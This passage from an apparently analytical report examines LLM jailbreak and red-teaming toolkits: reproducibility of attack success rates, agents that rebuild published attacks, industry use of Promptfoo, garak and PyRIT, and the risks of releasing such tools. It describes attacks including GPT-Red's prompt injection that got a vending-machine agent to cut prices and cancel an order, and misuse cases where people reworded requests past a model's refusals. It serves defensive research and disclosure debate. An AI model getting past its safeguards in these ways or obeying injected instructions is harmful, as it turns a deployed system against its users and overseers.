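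Papers also leave out details that seem minor. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B under six set-ups, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen. They varied the system prompt, the numerical precision of the model's weights, the filter that removes unusable tokens, and the chat template (the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins). GCG succeeded 47% of the time without a system prompt and between 71% and 85% of the time with one. If a paper omits these details, its reported success rate for GCG on this model could be any of these figures.

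Unreported retries have a similar effect. Suppose an attack on the library's chatbot uses a second model to reword each request, and the first rewording is garbled for 20 novels in 100. The original code retries until the rewording is usable, but the paper doesn't mention this, so someone else's copy sends the garbled text. If usable requests succeed 60% of the time and garbled ones never do, the original scores 60% and the copy 48%.

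Commercial models add a further problem because one name can cover several versions. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences. Of these, 53 gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and none of the 53 discussed the omission. To measure how much the version matters, the reviewers gave models a secret key to protect and attacked each one 1,000 times. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. Open models have the same problem when people download compressed copies. In one set of CodeLlama 7B copies, attacks succeeded 19% of the time on the uncompressed model and 58% to 70% of the time on the compressed ones.

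An exact version number helps only while the model is still available. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, which lists the loss of models for comparative studies among the downsides of retiring models. Settings can disappear too. Anthropic's latest interface rejects the temperature setting, so Generation Exploitation, which works by varying such settings, can't run there as designed.

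Judge models also become unavailable. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini, the judge in OpenRT's experiment, on 14 January 2027. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that even a new version of the same commercial judge can change a result drastically. For hosted models, *SoK* (2025) sensibly treats a success rate as a measurement from a certain date, not a fixed property of the model.

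### Errors in shared code

A shared toolkit saves researchers from rebuilding each attack, but its bugs affect everyone who uses it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a newer research toolkit, reports one such bug in the code for GCG and similar attacks. These attacks search over tokens, but the user of a hosted chatbot can only type text, which the system then splits into tokens. As a result, some token sequences the search finds can't be produced by any text a user could type. Earlier tools checked for this using the attack string alone, so they missed cases where its first or last characters merge with the text next to it.

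The new toolkit checks the whole conversation. Over 3,000 GCG runs, it caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing tools did, and 94% of the runs contained at least one. This stricter check removes attacks that would never have worked in practice, but other corrections made GCG stronger. Together, the corrections raised its success rate on some models by up to 28% compared with older code, with the same model weights and requests.

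Processing several prompts together can change the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the replies matched those to the same prompts processed one at a time in 19% of cases with the usual code and 71% with a corrected version. *AdversariaLLM* recommends saving every token sent to the model, because some chat templates insert the current date. Even with identical tokens, different hardware can produce slightly different results.

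Many researchers still write their own code for each paper. In the experience of Beyer and colleagues, researchers find the shared toolkits inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and can't count on anyone to maintain them. Universities give little credit for maintenance, so this is unlikely to change soon.

People who rebuild published attacks have to decide what the copy is for. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the developers read each attack's documentation, try several of the documented configurations on a separate set of prompts, and have people and language models assess the replies. They choose configurations partly by how well they work, which suits a benchmark that should contain strong attacks. This method is less suitable for checking a paper's claim, because the strongest configuration may not be the one that produced the published number. It can also be unfair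 to models the developers used while preparing the attacks, and they plan to exclude those models from version 1.1.

### How Jailbreak Foundry rebuilds an attack

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, aimed for copies that match the papers, and they gave the work to AI agents. Toolkit developers often take weeks or months to add a new attack by hand. The Foundry starts with the paper and, if the inventors released working code, a copy of that code. Three agents then take turns:

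| Agent | Underlying model | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | Gemini 3 Pro | A detailed specification of the attack |
| Coder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A module that carries out the specification |
| Auditor | GPT-5.1 Codex | A list of differences between the two |

The planner reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and lists the algorithm's steps, parameters and default values. It looks in the released code for anything the paper omits.

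The coder then writes the attack as a module with the same interface as all the others. A common library handles connections to models, logging and cost tracking, so the module needs little beyond the attack itself. For the 22 attacks with released code, this cut the total from 22,714 lines to 9,549. The coder also runs the module to make sure it works at all.

The auditor compares the module with the specification line by line, without running any code, and accepts it only if nothing is missing or different. Otherwise the coder revises the module and the auditor checks it again. No attack in the results went through more than five rounds, and a module that reaches the round limit goes on to the test even if the auditor hasn't accepted it.

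This check depends heavily on the planner, because the auditor gives the specification priority over the inventors' code. If the planner misreads the paper, the coder will implement the mistake and the auditor may well approve it. When the researchers replaced the planner's model with Kimi K2.5, the success rate of one complicated attack fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planner, it was 94%.

Finally, the module is tested with the paper's requests, target, settings and judge, as far as possible. If the paper used human judges, GPT-4o replaces them. If the module's success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, another agent, Claude Code, compares the module more thoroughly with the specification and any released code and gets one chance to repair it.

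### How closely the copies match

The Foundry rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, not counting the matched test. The fastest took three minutes and the slowest 96. On average, the copies' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

That average understates the errors because those in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring direction, the copies differed from their papers' scores by an average of 5.7 points. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and six of the 30 copies were off by more than 10 points, four of them scoring too high.

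The repair step also raises the mean, because it applies only to copies that score too low, even though some score far too high. It improved five of the six attacks it was used on and reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the mean over all 30 attacks would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below zero.

The printed results contain some small mistakes. For three attacks, the stated difference doesn't match the two success rates beside it: +1.2 should be +1.8, −2.2 should be −4.2, and −6.3 should be −9.5. The mean difference of +0.26 matches the success rates, but the mean absolute difference of 5.7 seems to come from the incorrect differences and is 5.9 when recalculated from the rates. Fang and colleagues also count 16 copies as scoring higher than their papers, but two of those are ties.

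A gap can appear even when the code is right. Many of the new success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests tests of only 50 requests. At that size, two or three different outcomes would explain a gap of about five points. The target or judge may also have changed since the original test. The researchers compared four of the copies with the inventors' code by hand and scored each out of 16 for fidelity. All four passed, with scores from 12 to 16, but one that scored 13 still had a success rate 13.5 points higher than its paper had reported.

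The two largest gaps show how much small details can matter. The copy that scored 20 points higher than its paper reported did so partly because it retried more reliably when a prompt came out wrong. This may make it more useful to a red team, but it no longer quite matches the published attack. The copy that fell 16 points short already matched the main logic of the inventors' code, and the researchers suspect differences in message formatting and default reply length.

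### What the inventors' code adds

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the inventors' code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The code added only about five percentage points for two simple attacks, but almost 49 for a complicated multi-turn attack.

According to the researchers, the main idea of each attack was already clear from the text, and the code mostly supplied defaults and exact output formats. This is a good argument for releasing code if the goal is to test defences, because someone who rebuilds an attack from the paper alone may produce a weak copy and wrongly conclude that a defence stops it.

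The argument is weaker if the goal is to reproduce the published numbers. The five papers reported an average of 77.0%. Copies made without the code averaged 10.5 points below that, and copies made with it averaged 9.3 points above. The researchers also didn't choose the five at random, since they included attacks whose copies had most exceeded the published results.

The full set of 30 shows a similar pattern. Copies of the eight attacks without released code scored an average of 4.5 points below the papers' results, and copies of the 22 with code scored 2.0 points above. But the mean absolute gap was 5.2 points without code and 6.2 with it. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different attacks, but having the code seems to have made the copies stronger without bringing them any closer to the published results.

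### Thirty attacks on ten models

Once the attacks share an interface, testing them all on the same models takes little extra programming. Fang and colleagues ran the 30 copies against ten models, with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. Three of the models show how much the results varied:

| Target | Average success rate | Lowest | Highest | Attacks that never succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
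| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% | 15 |

The average is a fair summary for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because every attack worked at least half the time. It is misleading for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, because half the attacks never succeeded, but one worked on 82% of the requests and another on 51%.

Mousetrap, the attack with the 82% rate, also did very well against GPT-5.2 in OpenRT's experiment. Both attacks that worked on GPT-OSS-120B date from 2025. Without them, the model's average would have been 5%, and a harness containing only attacks from 2024 or earlier would have missed the model's two worst weaknesses. This is the best reason to add new attacks quickly, even if some copies are imperfect.

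The same variation makes it risky to generalise about types of attack. On GPT-4, adaptive attacks, which learn from the target's replies, had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that simply sample many variants. On GPT-5.1, the adaptive attacks averaged 26.8% and the sampling attacks 50.9%. But two of the five sampling attacks are versions of the same attack, with success rates of 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1, while the other three average about 24%. The result is therefore weak evidence against OpenRT's finding that adaptive attacks now dominate.

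The test is less useful for ranking the attacks themselves, because each ran with the budget set in its own paper. PAIR, for example, used far more tokens per request than some attacks with similar success rates.

### What the Foundry leaves out

The common test uses only AdvBench, and a search engine could answer many of its requests. All the attacks are text only, and none needs access to the model's weights, so the Foundry doesn't cover GCG. A person would have to change the common library to add such attacks.

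Most of the targets were already old when the July 2026 version of the paper appeared. Anthropic had retired both of the Claude models by then, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o in January 2027 and GPT-5.1 in April. Anthropic also retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Foundry's coder, on 30 November 2026. Other researchers can run the system with newer models, but the experiment with the planner suggests that they should then check the results again.

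### Agents that extend the toolkits

The Foundry's agents copy attacks that people invented. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms, mostly by recombining published ones, and did much worse without a library of earlier methods. In *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents maintained a library of attack methods and added to it after studying which attempts had failed.

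If toolkits increasingly grow this way, programs like the Foundry's auditor will do more of the checking, and it will be more important for people to compare a sample of the copies with the originals, as Fang and colleagues did for four of theirs. They acknowledge that easier reproduction could help attackers as well as defenders. They also warn that a paper or its code could contain hidden instructions that steer the agents reading it, so they want future versions of the system to treat both as untrusted input.

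## Who uses the tools and for what

No public register lists who runs these toolkits. The evidence comes mainly from what model developers and vendors publish about their own work. It can show that an organisation used a tool, but it seldom shows how many weaknesses the tool found.

### Testing a model before release

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used Promptfoo in 2025 to compare its Kimi K2 model with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The company combined plugins for harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security with several strategies, including Crescendo. Because replies vary, it generated three prompts for each combination, or six if the plugin worked in both English and Chinese. People also reviewed the results, with one reviewer per test set to keep the standard consistent.

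In the crime category, Kimi K2 passed every plain request but only 56% of the Crescendo attacks. Qwen3 passed 59% of those attacks and DeepSeek-V3 about 32%. The percentages fit 66 attacks, so Kimi K2 and Qwen3 were only two attacks apart, while DeepSeek-V3's lower score is probably not due to chance. All four models passed every plain request in the privacy category, but this result is less meaningful than it seems because several of those plugins test whether an application leaks records from a database or a user's session, and a model tested on its own normally has neither.

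NVIDIA has tested at least one of its models with garak, other test sets, and its own data on child safety. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model unrelated to Kimi K2, describes how the model's developers used the LIBRA-EVAL framework to run about 200 prompts from each of 72 datasets.

Other developers write their own tests. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 224 Korean prompts from the developer's annotators and an in-house red-teaming event. Of these, 78% build up to the harmful request over several messages. With GPT-5 as the judge, attacks succeeded against A.X K2 12.1% of the time when it answered without extended reasoning, compared with 59.4% for its predecessor and 21.9% for Qwen3.5. The rate rose when A.X K2 reasoned first. A Korean developer has good reason to write its own prompts because much of the public material is in English, but outsiders can't check the verdicts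 unless it releases those prompts.

OpenAI has used both public and private tests. Its safety evaluations hub lists StrongREJECT as one of two jailbreak evaluations, but by July 2026 the company considered the commonly used robustness tests too easy for its latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an internal attacker model, specialised in prompt injection, that the company now also uses. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. It rewarded GPT-Red for each successful attack, and the defenders for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task.

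In a copy of a published prompt-injection challenge, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red teamers did so in 13%. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts on each side, so some of the gap could be due to GPT-Red making more attempts. OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

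Another OpenAI experiment is more relevant to the open toolkits, which usually use a general-purpose model with instructions as the attacker. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 in that role with GPT-Red in ten data-theft scenarios, and GPT-Red succeeded in more of them while using fewer tokens. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a team with only an off-the-shelf attacker model will miss some attacks that a specially trained one would find.

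OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is weak evidence that it resists other attackers, because it was trained on attacks from GPT-Red. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injections, it failed about a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

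### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform for companies that run AI agents. OpenAI said it would continue to develop the open-source project, and Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promised that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, which puts Promptfoo's earlier funding at about $23.4 million. Promptfoo announced on 16 March that it had joined OpenAI, and the tool has kept its permissive MIT licence.

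OpenAI, Promptfoo's new owner, competes with many of the developers whose models the tool tests, including Moonshot. Promptfoo also names Anthropic as a user. A TinyFish newsletter criticizes the loss of Promptfoo's independence, arguing that "that neutrality was the product". It objects that the default red-team grader runs on GPT-5 and that nobody has announced a formal separation between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial platform.

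The licence addresses part of the criticism by letting anyone inspect the code, or copy it and develop a separate version, although attracting the project's roughly 250 contributors to that version would be much harder. Testers who distrust the default grader can choose another.

The hosted services are more of a problem because a competitor that uses Promptfoo's default services to write its attacks presumably sends OpenAI a description of the product it is testing. The founders' promise to support many providers doesn't address this, and neither company's announcement mentions it. None of this shows that Promptfoo's results favour OpenAI. A direct check would be to have several graders judge the same saved replies and see whether the default grader rates OpenAI's models more favourably than people do.

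In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement, giving the company another reason to maintain the tool. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to check any grader they recreate before relying on it to detect regressions.

Larger companies are also buying other red-teaming businesses. Agent Security Index lists announced deals by Zscaler for SPLX, Anaconda for Enkrypt AI and CrowdStrike for Dreadnode. The CrowdStrike deal had not closed by 9 November 2026. None of these buyers is a leading model developer, so they have less of a stake in how the models compare.

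### Companies that build applications

Promptfoo makes the largest claims about corporate use. Webster and D'Angelo said in March that more than 350,000 developers had used it, that 130,000 were active each month, and that teams at over 25% of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. According to The Next Web, Promptfoo claimed in July 2025 to have more than 125,000 developers and over 30 Fortune 500 companies as users.

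Promptfoo's earlier figure counted companies running its enterprise platform in production, whereas the later one, a quarter of the Fortune 500 (125 companies), counted any company with a team that relied on the tool. The fourfold difference is therefore not a reliable measure of growth over the eight months between them. Promptfoo also does ordinary evaluation, such as comparing two prompts for accuracy, so neither figure shows how many customers use it for red teaming.

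Vendors also package the free tools for their own customers. NVIDIA offers garak inside NeMo Auditor, an early-access product that can scan any model a customer reaches through NVIDIA's gateway. garak is free, but NVIDIA requires a paid AI Enterprise licence to use NeMo Auditor in production. Microsoft has similarly built PyRIT into its Foundry platform.

Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, teaches its users to run garak. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) writes for a team that has just released an internal chatbot, has never heard of jailbreaking, and wants to test the model on hardware it already owns. The tutorial shows who Red Hat expects to run garak, but not how many customers do.

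Companies also use the research judges to compare models. The cloud provider Ubicloud tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open models with tools that included the judges from StrongREJECT and HarmBench. It sent the requests through a connection that added no instructions or filters except those a benchmark required. That is a sensible way to compare models, but a finished application would normally have its own instructions and perhaps filters. Two of the open models ran on their developers' services in China. If those services filter replies, a company running the same models on its own machines could get different results.

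### Researchers and government institutes

Academic researchers often choose which parts of a harness to use based on how much compute they require. *MR-Eval dashboard* combines 16 role-play templates with all 520 AdvBench requests, for 8,320 test cases per model. For PAIR and PEZ (a gradient-based search), it uses HarmBench's pipeline with only 159 behaviours, because both methods run a separate search for each behaviour and the compute quickly adds up. The templates and the searches are therefore tested on different requests, which could explain part of any difference in their success rates.

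AVID, the open archive of AI failures, publishes individual garak results as reports. In one of these, a version of Kimi K2 passed 23 of 25 checks on garak's live toxicity probe, a 92% score that the report marks in green (AVID, 2026). With so few replies, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%, even if the replies were independent. The attacker in that probe is GPT-2, so the result is also weak evidence of how the model would respond to a more capable attacker. The report is still useful as a public record, and others can repeat the test on a newer version of the model.

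The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a government body that uses these tools. It built Inspect and uses it for many of its own tests of leading models. Inspect lets such an institute run private test sets in a shared framework, so outsiders can examine the framework but not necessarily the test questions.

### What consultants still do by hand

A consultant has to test whatever application the client has built, often within days. Walton (2026) describes this work at the security company TrustedSec in *LLMHaxor Update*. A year earlier, consultants had to write code to connect PyRIT or a similar framework to a client's application. Walton finds that garak and the newer Augustus have made this much easier, and that a language model can now write the connecting code, but testing is still not point-and-click.

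Much of the remaining work is ordinary web testing. The tester has to log in, keep the session open, obtain access tokens and notice when they expire. Messages also need the right format, or they may test a different layer of the application than intended. Such faults can make a target look safer than it is. Suppose a login expires after 600 of 1,000 attacks, and the application answers the other 400 with an error page. If 30 of the first 600 attacks succeeded, the success rate was 5%, but a tool that counts the error pages as refusals will report 3%.

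Clients' rules cause Walton's other difficulties. The larger tools need many supporting packages, so consultants usually install them in a virtual machine and copy it for each client. They can't do this when a client requires all testing to take place on a machine it provides, which may have no internet access. For these jobs, Walton maintains a small tool that runs from a user's home directory without special permissions and uses a small local model. Walton recently had to add support for WebSockets, which keep a connection open during a conversation, because more chatbots now use them to send replies.

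Deciding what counts as a failure also takes time. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red teaming, does it. The company agrees with the client on what counts as a violation before testing starts, because the same program can protect a network or break into one. It then scores the user's request and the model's reply separately, and counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. When the target is a coding agent, cyber security experts judge whether what it built is dangerous.

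Oathout and colleagues also compared models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model broke the rules in 44% of cases, compared with less than 16% for each of the closed frontier models and less than 1% for the best two. Such percentages are meaningful only after preparatory work that a toolkit can't do, such as agreeing with a client where legitimate security research ends.

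### Stars, downloads and actual use

GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects, lets users mark a project with a star. Agent Security Index collected these figures on 9 November 2026:

| Tool | Stars | Latest release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promptfoo | 26,998 | 25 October 2026 |
| garak | 9,967 | 16 October 2026 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 7,447 | 5 November 2026 |
| Giskard | 5,947 | 25 October 2026 |
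| PyRIT | 4,777 | 4 September 2026 |
| Inspect | 3,209 | 7 November 2026 |
| DeepTeam | 3,093 | 12 November 2025 |
| AgentDojo | 1,008 | 27 October 2025 |

Stars are an imprecise measure of use, because people can star a project without installing it and the star remains after they stop using it. Inspect has about an eighth as many stars as Promptfoo, yet a government institute relies on it to test some of the most capable models.

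Download counts are also misleading because automated systems often reinstall a package each time they run. A company that does this for 50 code changes a day adds about 1,000 downloads in a month of 20 working days, while a consultant who installs the tool once and copies the virtual machine for 30 clients adds one. A count of organisations that run the tool regularly and fix something as a result would be better evidence, but nobody seems to publish one.

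### The OWASP manual, laws and standards

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, covers testing of models, applications and agents. It divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It calls for ethical testing, reproducible findings, measurable outcomes and cooperation with the system's defenders.

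The toolkits mostly automate the exploitation phase. At the camping shop, planning would include deciding which customer records the testers may touch. During reconnaissance and mapping, the testers would identify what the chatbot can read and change, including the product reviews. After a successful attack, they would check whether a hidden instruction still affected the chatbot the next day, and how much money or data the shop could lose. A scan could provide evidence for the report, but the shop would still have to repair the chatbot.

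Companies can ignore the manual because it is guidance, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. It refers to standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools without naming any. The requirement would not apply to a camping shop that merely uses such a model. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report red-teaming results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

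Companies can use jailbreak test results to show auditors how they manage risk under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular jailbreak toolkit. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, designed an early version of its jailbreak benchmark partly to supply records for such audits. The benchmark's main measure, the resilience gap, is the share of acceptable replies to plain requests minus the share under attack.

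If a shop's chatbot gives acceptable replies to 95% of plain requests and 80% of attacks, the gap between the two rates is 15 percentage points. A worse chatbot, at 60% and 55%, has a gap of only 5 points. An auditor who saw only the gap would prefer the worse chatbot, so the shop should record both rates.

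## Whether publishing the tools helps attackers or defenders

Companies and institutes that publish their red-teaming results mostly test systems they own or have permission to attack, but the tools don't restrict users to such systems. Agent Security Index lists PyRIT, Promptfoo, Inspect and AgentDojo under the MIT licence, and garak, Giskard, DeepTeam and AI-Infra-Guard under Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone download, change and redistribute the code, so criminals can run the same scans as red teams.

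### The case against release

To use a jailbreak from a research paper, a reader has to understand the algorithm, rebuild the prompts, connect the code to a model and work out why the first few attempts fail. A toolkit removes most of that work, as the developers acknowledge. Lopez Munoz and colleagues write that PyRIT's approach "lowers the barrier to entry for conducting adversarial ML attacks". They count this as a benefit because they have security researchers in mind. Fang and colleagues are more worried about Jailbreak Foundry and concede that it "may lower the barrier for misuse".

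Collecting many attacks in one toolkit may give attackers more than convenience. When Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, only five succeeded on at least 20% of the requests. Someone who rebuilt one of the 30 at random would have had a one-in-six chance of picking one of those five, but someone with the whole collection could try every attack and keep the best.

New attacks can also spread faster than fixes. The Foundry rebuilt an attack in about half an hour on average. Before the release of Phi-3, Microsoft's red team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidate models, and the developers retrained the models between rounds. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the six weeks covered 15 kinds of harm and several models. Still, retraining and retesting a model usually takes longer than downloading a module.

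With open models such as Vicuna, the fix may never arrive, because the developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

### The case for release

Chao and colleagues give three reasons for publishing JailbreakBench's attack prompts: the code for most attacks was already public, anyone with a search engine could find most of the information the prompts are meant to elicit, and developers can train models on the prompts to make them more resistant.

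The second reason is the weakest. It may hold for JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, but an attacker can apply the same methods to other requests. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, wrote HarmBench's contextual behaviours to be hard to answer with a search engine.

Some evidence supports the third. Within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, other researchers were using its prompts, judge instructions or behaviours, and Chao and colleagues count Google's Gemini 1.5 team among them. HarmBench's R2D2 experiment suggested that developers need many kinds of attacks.

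Publication also lets outsiders check results. Chouldechova and colleagues could challenge an earlier comparison of jailbreaks because they had that study's requests. If those requests had stayed private, the original ranking might have gone unchallenged.

Small companies have few alternatives to free tools. A camping shop with a chatbot, for example, can't hire a red team like Microsoft's, so without these tools it would have to trust its supplier's claim that the chatbot is safe. Skilled attackers can manage without a toolkit more easily than the shop can.

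### What a toolkit adds to a published paper

Withholding a toolkit leaves the paper in circulation, so the fair comparison is between the paper alone and the paper with the toolkit. The parts of a toolkit differ in how much they help each side:

| What the toolkit adds | Value to an attacker | Value to a defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact prompts, default settings and retries | High, because a copy made from the paper alone is often weaker | High, because a weak copy makes a defence look better than it is |
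| Many attacks behind one interface | High if the easy attacks fail | High, because one weak spot is enough to cause harm |
| Connections to many models | Low if the attacker has one target | High when comparing suppliers or versions |
| An automatic judge | Low for a single request, higher for a long search | High, because nobody can read thousands of replies |
| Logs, error margins and reports | Very low | High, because the developer has to reproduce and fix each failure |

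An attacker who wants one customer's address from the camping shop can stop at the first success, however many attempts failed before it. The shop has to find as many leaks as it can, fix them and test again. Much of the code in a scanner or harness exists to help with the shop's job.

The attacks are useful to both sides, but attackers may not need the elaborate ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than the strings GCG computes, and that jailbreaking most models takes few resources. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector, in which the attackers relied on simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

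This evidence dates from January 2025 or earlier, and it applies only while the easy attacks still work. If hand-written prompts fail against the best-defended models, for which FAR.AI's price estimates were highest, attackers will have more reason to use automated search. The toolkits could then become most useful to them against the models whose misuse would do the most damage.

Withholding code also protects less than it once did, because agents such as the Foundry's can rebuild many attacks from the paper alone. An attacker who is content with an open model can choose one without safety training and skip the jailbreak. A toolkit therefore adds risk mainly when it works on hosted models that are clearly more capable than open ones.

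### Evidence of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cyber cases involve spies, extortionists and a lone hacktivist. Two of the groups used public frameworks such as PentAGI, in which AI agents carry out the stages of a break-in. Although the report names a lot of software in the cyber cases, it does not name garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo or any other jailbreak toolkit in those cases or in the influence cases.

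In two of the influence cases, people got around a refusal by rewording the request. A producer of pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants. Claude refused, and the producer attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The builder of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording and carried on.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similarly simple methods. The typical jailbreak it reports is a false persona, such as a security expert auditing a device. The Android malware PROMPTSPY contains a fixed persona prompt, a very basic form of stored attack. The report also names two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, that a group with suspected links to China used against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform. Both tools automate hacking, not jailbreaking.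 The report's sections on exploits, malware and reconnaissance mention no jailbreak toolkit.

Google Threat Intelligence Group said in its previous report, which covered late 2025, that it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by advanced persistent threats (well-resourced and often state-backed hacking groups).

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that Russian-speaking malware developers whose direct requests failed had asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and assembled them. The closest example of a packaged jailbreak tool is de3u, the software at issue in a lawsuit that Microsoft announced in January 2025. Microsoft accused a group of using de3u and stolen customer keys to sell access to its image generator, and said the software also tried to bypass the content filters. De3u was built for one service and had no connection to the red-teaming tools.

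Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* reports that jailbreaks are becoming repeatable workflows with testing and retry logic. Toolkits provide those functions, but a short script could too, so the finding doesn't show where the attackers got their code. Bitsight sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in the trend.

Investigators at Anthropic and Google do not mention PyRIT or garak, which is some evidence that jailbreak toolkits are not yet important to criminals. The investigators evidently name public software when they recognise it, and they would have had good reason to name these tools.

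Model providers might not recognise a jailbreak toolkit, because they see the prompts but not the program that sent them. An attacker could also search for a working prompt using an open model on their own computer, then paste only the finished prompt into a commercial chatbot. If the attacker uses only the open model, no provider sees any of the prompts.

Published cases are also a small selection. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If 5% of the people behind them had used a jailbreak toolkit, and investigators could recognise it one time in ten, only about four accounts would be identifiable. A report on the most notable cases could easily omit all four.

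### The comparison with Metasploit

Supporters of open release often point to Metasploit, which has supplied working exploits to attackers and defenders for more than twenty years. Criminals certainly use it. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, detected more than 10,000 servers controlling malware in 2020 and linked about a tenth of them to Metasploit, though some presumably belonged to red teams. Researchers can recognise such servers by how they respond over the network, whereas a jailbreak prompt usually carries no sign of the tool that produced it.

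Studies of conventional software suggest that disclosure increases both attacks and repairs. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) examined flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure and found 2 to 100,000 times as many attacks afterward. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a software company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

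*Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) found that a public proof-of-concept exploit predicted criminal attacks on a flaw better than the flaw's official severity score did. The best predictor was an exploit for sale on the black market, where sellers package attacks for buyers with little skill. This is a correlation, since researchers and criminals may simply be drawn to the same flaws, but it fits the worry that packaging exploits for unskilled users leads to more attacks.

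The benefits of disclosure depend on a patch, and a jailbreak often has none. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the exploit no longer works, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one prompt may leave thousands of similar prompts that still succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will make it do so. On this view, safety training makes attacks harder but can't rule them out. The researchers still expect better engineering to largely contain prompt injection, as it has the buffer overflow, a memory flaw that was common in the early 2000s.

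Other differences favour the defenders of hosted models. When OpenAI blocks a template, the change reaches all its users at once, whereas a conventional patch helps only the people who install it. The provider can also spot a burst of malicious prompts and close the account sending them. Stolen API keys weaken this protection. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report used other people's keys for a month, and the traffic was mixed with the owners' own.

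A Metasploit exploit can give an attacker control of somebody else's computer, while a jailbroken chatbot usually produces text that the attacker still has to put to use. Indirect prompt injection is closer to a Metasploit exploit because it makes a victim's own agent act against them. Publishing code that automates such attacks on deployed agents therefore calls for more caution than publishing a list of old role-play prompts.

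### Ways to limit a release

Chao and colleagues sent their attack prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing them. This takes little effort and gives the companies time to respond, but it works less well than in conventional security, where a flaw usually affects one product. A jailbreak may work on a dozen models, including open ones that nobody maintains. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers accept flaw reports in a standard format and that a shared system pass each report to everyone affected.

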